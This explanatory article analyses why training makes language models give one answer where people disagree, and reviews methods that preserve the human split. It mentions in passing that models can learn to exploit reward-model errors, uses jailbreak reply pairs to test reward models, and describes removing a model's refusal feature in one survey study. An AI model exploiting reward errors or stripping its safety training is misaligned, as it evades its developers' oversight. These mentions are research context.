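When developers train a model on labelled examples, they adjust it to give each recorded answer a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the training set contains many messages that each divide people 60/40, and nothing in the text indicates which of them will get a "no". If a single annotator labels each message, about 60% of the labels will be "yes". A model that gives "yes" a probability of q then has an average error of:

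average error = −0.6 × ln q − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

The error is lowest at q = 0.6, so the model learns the human split even though no message has more than one label. If each label is instead the majority vote of five annotators, about 68% of the labels will be "yes", and the model learns that share. With 100 annotators per message, it learns about 97%. A larger panel identifies the majority more reliably, but its majority vote removes more of the minority's answers.

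This mechanism requires training examples that resemble the divided case. It could easily explain why a model trained on toxicity labels collapses to a single answer. It is a weaker explanation for uniform advice about whether a manager should admit to fearing layoffs, since few labelling projects include such questions.

### From a 51/49 preference to one answer

Annotators often disagree when they compare replies for RLHF. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier projects. Developers usually turn these comparisons into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply a score r and assumes that:

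share who prefer reply 1 to reply 2 = e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If a share p of people prefers reply 1, the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the human odds:

r₁ − r₂ = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Xiao and colleagues use the example of a 51/49 preference, where the rewards for the two answers differ by only 0.04. The difference is 0.41 for a 60/40 preference and 4.6 for 99/1. An accurate reward model still contains the split, because anyone could convert the 0.04 back into 51%.

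The split disappears when developers train the assistant to maximize reward. If the assistant gives reply 1 with probability q, its expected reward is:

expected reward = r₂ + q × (r₁ − r₂)

Since r₁ is higher than r₂, the expected reward rises with q and is highest at q = 1, where the assistant gives reply 1 every time. This is true whether 51% or 99% of people prefer reply 1. The size of the majority affects only how much reward the assistant gains by always giving that reply. At 51/49, an assistant that copied the human split would score 0.02 below one that always gave the majority's reply.

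### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers seldom maximize reward alone, because an assistant can learn to exploit errors in the reward model. They subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant's probabilities move away from those of the starting model, which has usually already gone through instruction tuning. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, multiplied by a number β that sets its strength. If the starting model gives reply 1 with probability s, the assistant's objective is:

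objective = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂ − β × [q × ln(q ÷ s) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − s))]

At the best value of q, the slope of this objective is zero:

(r₁ − r₂) − β × [ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) − ln(s ÷ (1 − s))] = 0

Replacing r₁ − r₂ with the logarithm of the human odds and rearranging gives:

q ÷ (1 − q) = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × [p ÷ (1 − p)]^(1/β)

The final odds equal the starting model's odds times the human odds to the power of 1/β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula for any number of replies, in which training multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results.

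The table applies the formula to a 60/40 preference.

| Starting model's share for the majority's reply | Final share, β = 1 | Final share, β = 0.5 | Final share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 37% |
| 30% | 39% | 49% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 99% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

If the starting model favours neither reply and β = 1, the assistant reproduces the human split. At β = 0.1, the human odds of 1.5 to 1 (60%) become about 58 to 1, so the assistant gives the majority's reply 98% of the time. If the starting model already favours that reply by 70 to 30, the odds at β = 1 are 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5 to 1, or 78%. Xiao and colleagues stress that this distortion from the starting model remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, and they propose a different penalty that would remove it.

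In the row for an even starting model, β changes the human odds in the same way that temperature changes a model's own probabilities. But training builds the change into the model, so sampling at temperature 1 does not undo it.

A small majority does not always become near-certainty once developers add the penalty. With an even starting model and β = 0.1, a 51/49 preference gives the majority answer a final share of only 60%. A β of about 0.01 raises that share to 98%. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

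*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, if the starting model gives every answer some probability, the penalty keeps all of those probabilities above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This is a weak guarantee for a minority answer, because an assistant that gives one answer 98% of the time will usually give it ten times in a row. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better account, in which maximizing expected reward creates the pressure towards one answer and the penalty only opposes it.

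### What the formula assumes

The formula describes the best possible result of training for an assistant that can represent any set of probabilities. Real training may stop well before then, sometimes deliberately, leaving the assistant closer to the starting model. The formula also assumes an accurate reward model. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the difference between two scores multiplies the final odds by about 2.7.

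Preferring a reply is also different from applying a label. If annotators compare "Yes, it's demeaning" with "No, it isn't", their preferences may well divide 60/40, as their judgments do. But 80 of the same 100 people might prefer a reply that explains both views to either of those answers. Reward training would then favour the balanced reply, which includes the minority's view. If a user later asked for a one-word answer, the formula would not predict it, because the annotators never compared one-word answers.

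Another difficulty is that many differently worded replies can express the same verdict. Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of replies from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model often gave nearly all of the probability to one reply in a pair, while the reward models' preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and usually shrinks with every token. But a model could strongly favour some texts over others and still divide its answers evenly between "yes" and "no".

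### One reward for people who differ

The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a single score and treats disagreement as random variation around it. A 60/40 preference produces a score difference of 0.41 whether 60 people firmly prefer one reply and 40 the other, or all 100 are unsure. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference training, reports a proof that comparisons between two replies cannot identify hidden types of annotator. Researchers would need rankings of three or more replies to identify them.

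In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what one reward model learns from such mixed preferences. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or their criterion for choosing. They prove that when hidden context affects the choices, the reward model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the share of people who would prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

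The Borda count can underweight a minority with a lot at stake. In the researchers' example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly wealthy students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information makes each of the 20% who need it better off by 10 points and each of the other 80% worse off by one point. Students gain 1.2 points on average from seeing it, but the reward model gives a reply that includes it a lower score because 80% prefer a reply without it.

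Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also point out that Borda count gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. An annotator could vote insincerely against a popular reply to help a less popular one.

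The researchers trained reward models on real preference data in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then tested the models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful output. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of pairs, and one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did so in 52.4%. A model trained on both sets, without labels to distinguish them, did so in 25.1%, so it followed neither criterion consistently.

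To detect such conflicts, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each reply a range of scores instead of one. In one version, differences between replies accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method detected missing information without any record of which criterion the annotators had used. For messages like the manager's, it might reveal that people disagree about "demeaning", but not what they take the word to mean.

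### Collapse without a human majority

Models also collapse toward a single answer on tasks that involve no human preference. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 runs. When asked to flip a fair coin, it answered "heads" 85% of the time. Yet it described the distributions accurately when asked.

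To find out when this problem arises, the researchers tested OLMo-2, whose developers released versions from every stage of training. They measured the average total variation distance between the model's answers and five target distributions.

| Version of OLMo-2 | Average distance from the target | Increase from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | |
| After instruction tuning on example answers | 0.321 | 0.085 |
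| After direct preference optimization (DPO) | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 | 0.031 |

DPO trains an assistant on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, but in theory it has the same optimum as reward training with the KL penalty. DPO accounts for about 44% of the increase in error, tuning on example answers for 41%, and RLVR for 15%. The base model's distance from the targets was already more than half the final model's, so some of the error predates all three stages.

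The distance also rose in Mistral 7B, from 0.20 in the base model to 0.45 in the tuned one, although its developers describe the tuning as supervised, with no RLHF. Further training a Qwen model on code, without instructions, did not have this effect. Jang and colleagues also varied the size of the weight change from OLMo-2's first tuning stage. The distance grew with the size of the change, reaching 0.410 at 1.25 times its original size.

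Instruction tuning may have this effect because its examples usually show one suitable answer to each request. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which tuning on example answers preserved diversity and only DPO reduced it. Part of Liu's work concerned answers to factual questions, whereas Jang and colleagues asked for random draws, so the results may differ because the tasks did. Neither study measured how models' answers divide on moral or evaluative cases.

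Errors in learning can also narrow a model's answers. Suppose a model should answer "yes" 50% of the time, but half of training runs produce a model that says it 30% of the time and the other half produce one that says it 70% of the time. The average is right, but each model is more one-sided than it should be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that this kind of variation between training runs contributed to collapse in small GPT models trained on artificial languages with known probabilities. No one had rewarded these models for favouring common answers.

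### Why too little context narrows predictions

Survey research offers another reason to doubt that reward training explains everything. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a 2024 election survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan. The researchers gave three open models each respondent's answers to 28 questions and five demographic facts, then asked them to predict the same person's answers to 14 other questions. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a conventional statistical method that combines many decision trees and involves no language model or reward training.

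They divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones, so a ratio below 1 means the predictions varied too little. The ratio was 0.72 for the random forest, compared with 0.85 for gpt-oss 120B, 0.84 for Qwen3.5 27B and 0.67 for Gemma3 27B. On whether a strong leader should be able to ignore parliament and elections, it was 0.20 for the random forest and between 0.32 and 0.46 for the language models.

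Predictions narrow in this way whenever the available facts do not determine the answer. Suppose 100 respondents have identical profiles, and 60 answer yes and 40 answer no. The most accurate strategy is to predict yes for all of them, which is right 60 times but leaves no variation. Predicting yes for a random 60 of them and no for the rest reproduces the split but is right only 52 times on average. A predictor can recover the variation without losing accuracy only if it has information that distinguishes the 60 from the 40.

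The survey results fit this explanation. A simpler statistical model using only the demographic facts had a ratio of 0.38, far below the random forest's 0.72, though the choice of method may explain some of the difference. The same incentive may affect assistants. RLVR rewards a single correct answer, and Ni and colleagues found that RLVR models were usually worse than their RLHF counterparts at estimating divided cases.

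Ku and colleagues also tried to undo safety training by removing the internal feature that produces refusals, then tested the modified models. The ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss, but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma3. Safety training therefore does not narrow answers in every model. But this procedure leaves most effects of instruction tuning and reward training in place, so the results provide little evidence about preference training as a whole.

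The study also measures variation between respondents, not between repeated answers about one case. A model could predict a realistic variety of answers across respondents and still give the same answer every time for each one, as the random forest does. The random forest's result shows that narrow survey predictions can arise without reward training, but it does not explain why a chatbot gives the same advice 20 times.

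### Instructions that supply a default label

A model that retains some uncertainty can still lose it if its instructions specify how to handle unclear cases. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 social media comments, mostly in Bengali, by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. For unclear comments, the guidelines prescribed "Other" for topic, "Neutral" for sentiment, and "No" for both hatefulness and sarcasm.

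The researchers compared the models with human annotators on 500 comments.

| Label | Humans | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: Other | 291 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 169 |
| Sentiment: Neutral | 316 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 173 |
| Hateful: Yes | 46 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| Sarcastic: Yes | 35 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 33 |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok used the default labels much more often than people did. On average, the four models missed about 80% of the comments that people labeled hateful and 75% of those labeled sarcastic. The models nearly always agreed that a comment was not sarcastic, but their agreement about which comments were sarcastic was no better than chance. Judging the models only by how often they gave the same label would therefore overestimate their reliability.

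A default rule can also reverse a majority. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment hateful and a model estimates this correctly. If the model answers "No" by default when people disagree this much, it will give the minority's label every time.

It is less certain that the rule caused the collapse. Pramanik and colleagues report no comparison with instructions that lacked it. The human annotators followed the same guidelines but relied less on the defaults. Claude chose "Other" and "Neutral" less often than people did, and labelled 231 comments negative, compared with 90 for the humans. The models may also have had trouble with Bengali slang and irony, and their prompt included an instruction to prioritize neutral labels where appropriate. The rule probably contributed, but it affected the models very differently.

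### How much each cause can explain

The advice dilemmas in STAR offered no default label, so the Bengali result cannot explain why a single model's answers agreed more than 91% of the time on dilemmas that split people about evenly. Reward maximization is a better candidate, but it cannot explain the agreement alone. If people are exactly evenly divided, the human odds are 1 to 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the formula predicts that the assistant will keep the starting model's shares, whatever the value of β.

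A slight preference in the population could tip a model toward one answer, even if a panel of ten is too small to reveal it. With an even starting model and β = 0.1, a 56/44 preference is enough to produce 91% agreement. Ten people drawn from such a population will split 5–5 about 23% of the time, almost as often as if the population were evenly divided. Reward training could therefore account for much of the collapse on these dilemmas if the penalty was weak. Developers would also need to have trained on similar preferences to explain why models from different families agreed as often as they did.

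Reward maximization is a much less convincing explanation when models reject a large majority's choice, as some of the strongest models did on STAR dilemmas with a clear majority among the annotators. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 preference would multiply the starting odds by about a million in the majority's favour, so a model trained on those annotators' preferences would almost never settle on the unpopular action. More likely, the developers' annotators had different preferences or chose replies for reasons other than the recommended action, or the reward model did not generalize to these dilemmas.

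Instruction tuning probably causes a substantial part of the collapse, before any reward training begins. On the random-draw tasks, it added almost as much error to OLMo-2 as DPO did, and SimBench also found that tuned models made narrower predictions than base models. But these tests don't show how much each stage contributes to the collapse on moral questions. To measure that, researchers would need to sample a model's judgments of the same disputed cases after each stage of training.

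## Methods that keep minority answers in the model

Developers can preserve minority answers by keeping the votes instead of a gold label, adding human values to the prompt, or no longer rewarding a model for always giving the majority's answer. These methods usually bring a model's answers closer to people's, but most tests use cases that closely resemble the ones people had already judged.

### Training on soft labels and individual annotators

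If a developer trains a model on the soft label for the manager's message, the target probability for "yes" is 0.6 instead of 1.

Annotator-level records also link each person's answers across items. A model can learn from these records to predict each person's answers, and the developer can combine the predictions into a predicted split among annotators.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third Learning with Disagreements shared task, a public competition that tested both approaches. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for new items in datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and natural language inference. Teams could predict the soft label, each annotator's answer, or both.

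*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came second overall. The team gave a language model ten earlier answers from one annotator and asked it how that person would answer a new item. They repeated this for every annotator of the item and counted the predicted answers to get a soft label. The table gives the errors in predicting individual annotators' answers when the examples given to GPT-4o were similar to the new item. For the two rating scales, the error is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, as a share of the scale's length.

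| Task | Form of answer | Always predicting the most common answer | GPT-4o with ten past answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Rating from 1 to 6 | 0.238 | 0.175 |
| Irony | Yes or no | 0.316 | 0.294 |
| Paraphrase | Rating from −5 to 5 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Natural language inference | One or more of three labels | 0.34 | 0.26 |

GPT-4o gained least on irony, where its soft labels were also only slightly better than a constant prediction. Their average total variation distance was 0.23, compared with 0.26 for the constant prediction.

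The large gain on paraphrases came partly from learning how individual annotators use the scale. One of the four annotators chose 0 far more often than the others, and the models reproduced this pattern. Such habits can make people's ratings differ even when they view the sentences the same way.

The models also tended to predict agreement on items that looked simple but divided people. In one exchange, someone recalls when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and another person replies, "How old are you?" More than half the annotators considered the reply ironic, although the first message contains no obvious cue for irony.

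Predicting individuals works only if their behaviour is consistent. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested this by training classifiers to recognise which of VariErr NLI's four annotators had given a label and explanation. The best classifier was right 56.5% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50. Some of this consistency is in how people write, since features such as the length of an explanation gave 50.2% accuracy on their own. The results show that the annotators have stable habits, but do not prove that they interpret the items consistently.

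The researchers then trained a separate add-on to a small language model for each annotator. They trained each add-on further to prefer its annotator's explanation to a colleague's for the same label. The resulting models imitated individual annotators more recognisably than prompted models did. This method preserves a minority's reasons as well as its labels, but each person has to label and explain many items first.

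### Explanations as cues to the split

A project that cannot pay for 100 votes per item could ask a few people to explain their answers and have a model estimate the full split from those explanations. Beiduo Chen and colleagues tried this on natural language inference in *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024). In a comparison by Wu, Wang and colleagues in *SHALA-LLM* (2026), the estimates had an average Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) of 0.208 from the ChaosNLI votes. A follow-up method that used model-written explanations reached 0.207.

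By comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a distance of 0.375 without explanations or further training. But the methods used different models, so the explanations may account for only part of the improvement.

Ignatev and colleagues ran a more controlled test, although their explanations came from an annotator's past answers, not from the new item. When the past answers represented the annotator's usual mix of labels, adding explanations improved GPT-4o's soft labels for natural language inference, reducing the distance from 0.44 to 0.38. But the distance rose from 0.42 to 0.45 for Claude Haiku 3.5 and from 0.36 to 0.44 for Llama 3.1 70B. The dataset has only 50 test items, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

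### Sampling human values in the prompt

Dynamic Moral Profiling varies the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Russo and colleagues developed it for their forum dilemmas, where models appealed to a much narrower set of values than people did. They counted how often each of their 60 values appeared in people's explanations, then estimated these frequencies separately for each topic.

For the second step they used a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution whose draws are themselves lists of shares that add up to one. They centred it on the overall frequencies of the values. A parameter called α controls how closely each topic follows those frequencies, and they set it to 10 to allow moderate differences. In the standard calculation, this has the same effect as adding ten imaginary mentions to each topic, distributed like the overall frequencies:

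estimated share = (mentions of the value in the topic + 10 × its overall share) ÷ (all mentions in the topic + 10)

Suppose honesty makes up 3.5% of mentions overall but 10 of the 40 mentions in one topic. Its estimated share for that topic is 10.35 ÷ 50, or about 21%, slightly below the observed 25%. The adjustment prevents a topic with few explanations from producing extreme estimates.

For each dilemma, the method draws as many value profiles as there are human judgments. Each profile goes into a prompt and might contain three weighted values, which the model must use to judge the dilemma. One profile may stress honesty and another compassion, so the verdicts can vary even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

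Dynamic Moral Profiling reduced the average gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts to 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the panel of models. This is the reported 64.3% relative improvement. The ten most common values' share of the models' mentions also fell from 81.6% to 51.3%, but remained well above the human figure. Profiles based on six broad moral categories, such as care and fairness, did not improve on the existing methods, so the specific values seem to matter.

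On the most divided dilemmas, the reported gap fell from 31 points to 5, a smaller gap than chance alone should produce with about 32 sampled verdicts per dilemma. The figure may therefore depend on how the researchers averaged their results. They also counted values across all the explanations in the dataset and do not mention holding back any dilemmas for testing. This probably gave the method only a small advantage, because the profiles contain no verdicts.

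### Changing what training rewards

Xiao and colleagues tackle the cause of collapse in reward training directly. They replace the usual penalty for leaving the starting model with a term that rewards variety, and call this preference matching. If an assistant gives reply 1 with probability q and reply 2 otherwise, its objective becomes:

objective = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂ − q × ln q − (1 − q) × ln(1 − q)

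The last two terms are the entropy of the assistant's answers, which is highest when it gives each reply half the time. At the best value of q, the slope of the objective is zero:

r₁ − r₂ = ln(q ÷ (1 − q))

The reward model sets the same difference, r₁ − r₂, equal to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer reply 1. The two expressions are equal only if q = p. If people split 60/40, the assistant therefore does best by giving the majority's reply 60% of the time. Moving from 60% towards 100% would still earn more reward, but the loss of entropy would outweigh the gain.

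The starting model does not affect the resulting shares, but the weight on the entropy term has to be right. At half the correct weight, the best share for the majority answer in a 60/40 preference would be 69% instead of 60%.

The formula would also spread probability over every possible text, including nonsense, so for language models Xiao and colleagues restrict it to replies that resemble natural language. They tested this version by measuring the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained assistant and the preferences of the reward model. The divergence was 29% lower than with standard RLHF for Llama-2-7B (1.57 versus 2.23) and 41% lower for OPT-1.3B (0.68 versus 1.16).

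These figures do not measure how closely the models match people's preferences. If the reward model's estimate of how many people prefer a reply is wrong, preference matching reproduces the error. Both models are small and old, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants.

SHALA-LLM instead uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's stated split. The model writes down a probability for each label, and the training rewards it for being close to the annotators' votes:

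reward = disagreement among annotators × (1 − Jensen-Shannon distance)

Wu and colleagues weighted each item by its disagreement, measured as the normalised entropy of the votes, so that the model would learn more from contested items. Unanimous items have a weight of zero.

The weight probably has much less effect than intended. The model writes four estimates for each item, and the algorithm subtracts the four rewards' average from each reward, then divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all four rewards by the same weight scales both the differences and the standard deviation equally, so the weight almost cancels out. Its main effect is to remove unanimous items, whose rewards are all zero.

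The results are consistent with this. On ChaosNLI, the method had a distance of 0.181 with the weight and 0.192 without it. On GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled for emotion, it did better without the weight (0.449 compared with 0.465). Each figure comes from a single training run, so neither difference means much.

Training on the votes made a much larger difference. Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on about 2,000 ChaosNLI items and tested it on others. Rewarding the model for the majority label increased its distance from the votes from 0.375 to 0.477, while training with SHALA-LLM reduced it to 0.181, about 52% below the untrained model. The reported 62.1% improvement is larger because it compares SHALA-LLM with the model trained on majority labels, which had moved further from the votes.

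An example from Wu and colleagues shows that a model can learn to spread its probability across labels without matching the human split. People gave 45% of their votes to entailment, 17% to neutral and 38% to contradiction. The untrained model put 100% on contradiction. After training, it put 50% on neutral and 30% on contradiction, which was closer to the human votes but gave the most probability to the label people chose least.

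SHALA-LLM also trains only the stated split, so the model's own verdicts might still collapse.

### From familiar questions to new ones

ChaosNLI's training and test items come from the same sources, so a model can improve on the test just by becoming less certain about every item. A stricter test compares the model with one that has only been made less certain overall.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) includes a comparison of this kind, using 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. One asks what priority the government should give to spending on education, which 53.8% of respondents called a top priority and 34.0% called important but not a top priority. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small assistant, on 70% of the questions, using the share of respondents who chose each answer as soft labels.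 He used another 15% to choose the best version and the remaining 15% to test it.

He measured the results with Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account. It is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved when turning one distribution into the other. Mistaking "top priority" for "should not be done" therefore counts for more than mistaking it for the next option down.

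| Version of the model | Average distance from people |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| The best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| After training, on questions it had seen | 0.12 |
| After training, on new questions | 0.13 |

The trained model did almost as well on new questions as on those it had trained on. But adjusting a single temperature, which cannot teach a model anything about particular questions, was enough for the fall from 0.22 to 0.17, more than half of the improvement. The further fall to 0.13 is better evidence of learning. Choosing a temperature for each question worked slightly better still, but requires the human answers to that question.

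Even the further fall may not reflect much understanding of what divides people. The model could have learned, for example, that Americans rarely choose the last option, and Jo reports no baseline that predicts the same shares for every question. Surveys also often repeat a question with one detail changed, so a test question about one kind of spending would hardly be new to a model trained on a similar question about education spending.

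Jo therefore ran a harder test, training the model on one topic and evaluating it on others. The eight topics included religion, gender, the environment and COVID-19. In all but one combination, training on one topic brought the model closer to people on another. Training helped most when the topics were related. For example, training on politics or COVID-19 improved predictions about trust in institutions.

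The larger gains on related topics suggest that the model learned something about opinions, because learning to hedge in general would not obviously help most there. Hedging could still explain why nearly every combination improved. Jo compared these models with the original but not with a temperature-adjusted version of it, so the results do not separate the two effects.

Training carried over less well to new questions when people could give any answer. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*. When asked what people read besides books, for example, 49 of 100 respondents said magazines and 43 said newspapers. He trained the model on 10% of the 8,714 questions and tested it on 80%. The average total variation distance fell by 0.14 on the training questions but by only 0.07 on new ones, where it was still 0.67. For about 20% of the new questions, the trained model produced no answer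 that any respondent had given, compared with about 30% before training.

The training also had side effects. After training on the survey questions, the model did worse in nearly all the general knowledge test subjects that Jo reports. After training on *Family Feud*, it did better on the same test but often wrote jokes without the punchline and left about one in three stories unfinished. A larger model might lose less, but Jo tested only this one.

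### Training on many kinds of disagreement

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested whether training transfers to entirely different datasets. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, preferences between chatbot replies and random draws of numbers. Each training example contains a description of the task followed by many answers in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it.

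Many first answers are possible, so the model's error is smallest when the probability it gives each answer matches how often that answer really occurs. The model learns from later answers to adjust these probabilities, for instance when the previous answers all came from the same person.

The researchers trained base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on seven datasets from other sources. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence for the three families on four of these datasets and on all seven.

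| Dataset not used in training | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | Spectrum-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys from many countries | 0.097 | 0.236 | 0.086 |
| Political opinions | 0.143 | 0.371 | 0.141 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.102 | 0.294 | 0.082 |
| Random draws from an urn | 0.085 | 0.156 | 0.035 |
| Average of all seven | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

Spectrum-tuned models were much closer to the target distributions than the developers' instruction-tuned versions. Their advantage over base models was smaller, as they did better in 10 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. Much of the average gain over base models comes from the urn draws, which involve no human judgment. Without those, the average distance from the target is 0.082 for base models and 0.075 for spectrum-tuned ones.

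Spectrum Tuning mostly preserves base models' existing abilities and makes them easier to use. Base models gave only about half of their probability to valid answers, and the researchers rescaled these probabilities before measuring the divergence. Spectrum-tuned models gave more than 90% to valid answers, so they would rarely answer a yes/no question with anything other than yes or no.

The training data matters as well as the method. Sorensen and colleagues trained some models in the same format on tasks that mostly test knowledge and ability, and the average divergence was 0.111, compared with 0.086 for the same number of examples from their own collection. This supports the idea that training on questions with one right answer narrows a model's predictions on other questions.

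Spectrum-tuned models match base models on standard tests of ability but generally do worse than instruction-tuned ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for giving the best single reply and for matching a distribution, because the two goals may fundamentally conflict.

Their results and Jo's rely on average distances, so they don't show how well a model identifies which cases in a new domain divide people. Ni and colleagues came closer by measuring variance correlation for their small trained models, but their test items came from the same datasets as the training examples. The missing test is to train a model on one subject, such as hate speech, and measure variance correlation on another, such as workplace messages.

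### What each method needs for a new case

Some of these methods require people to judge the new case first, while others use only answers to earlier cases.

| Method | Human answers needed for the new case | Human answers needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a soft label or individual votes | Many | None |
| Estimating the split from explanations | A few, with reasons | None |
| Setting a temperature for each question | Enough to know the split | None |
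| Predicting individual annotators | None | Past answers from the same people |
| Dynamic Moral Profiling | None | Explanations of judgments on the same topic |
| Preference matching | None | Comparisons between replies |
| Soft-label training and SHALA-LLM | None | Votes on similar cases |
| Spectrum Tuning | None | Answers from many other tasks |

The first three methods cannot help with a case that no one has been asked about yet. The others can produce a split of answers for such a case, but nobody can check that split without asking people.

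A small panel is enough to catch some serious errors. Suppose a trained model estimates that 95% of people would call a new message demeaning, but the true figure is 60%. If the company asks five people, at least two will say no about 66% of the time. That would happen only about 2% of the time if the model were right. The company could use the five answers to decide when to collect more, though they would be too few for a reliable soft label.

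## Whether a model should mirror human disagreement

A company whose model can estimate how people split on a case still has to decide how the model should use that estimate. Suppose an employee asks whether the manager's message is demeaning, and the model correctly estimates that people split 60/40. The model could respond in four ways.

| Response | What the employee reads |
|---|---|
| Answer at random in the human proportions | "Yes" in 60% of conversations, "No" in 40% |
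| Give one answer and report the split | "Yes, though about 40% of people would disagree" |
| Set out the reasonable answers | The case for each view, with no verdict |
| Decline to settle the question | "That is for the people involved to decide" |

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways in which a model can represent diverse views. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers. Its name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies, such as a culture or a school of thought.

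Steerable pluralism requires someone to choose the perspective first. If the company told its model to ignore the sender's intention, the model would call the manager's message demeaning every time. Declining to answer is not one of the three kinds of pluralism. Giving one answer and reporting the split is not one either, but Sorensen and colleagues suggest something close to it. They worry that a model that lists several answers may create a false balance between strong and weak ones, and propose that it also state the support for each.

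They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. A reasonable answer needs only suggestive evidence or agreement from a significant part of the population. Both answers about the manager's message are reasonable by this definition.

Later work focuses more on whose judgments count. Wu and Bodhwani ask developers to state whether a model is meant to represent a whole population, a country or a subgroup, and see potential for models that set out the reasonable answers within one group. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that the three kinds say too little about how roles, power and institutions shape people's values, and argues that models should not present every preference. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) extends the scheme to the people who grade a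 model's answers. For example, researchers could report separate scores from graders who accept only peer-reviewed evidence and graders who also accept lived experience.

### The case for preserving the split

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) go further than Plank's earlier work, arguing that developers should preserve human label variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). Developers first discarded disagreement as noise, then began to use it as a signal to improve their models. If that were its only use, they would have no reason to keep dissenting answers that did not improve performance. Xu and colleagues would keep those answers anyway, because they embody the diversity of human values.

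In one analysis of two collections of preferences between chatbot replies, people disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. This shows that much disagreement is legitimate, but not that it is valuable in itself. Someone who thinks moral questions have right answers could accept the figures and still hope that people will eventually agree. Sorensen and colleagues argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, which is a reason to value disagreement that such a person could accept.

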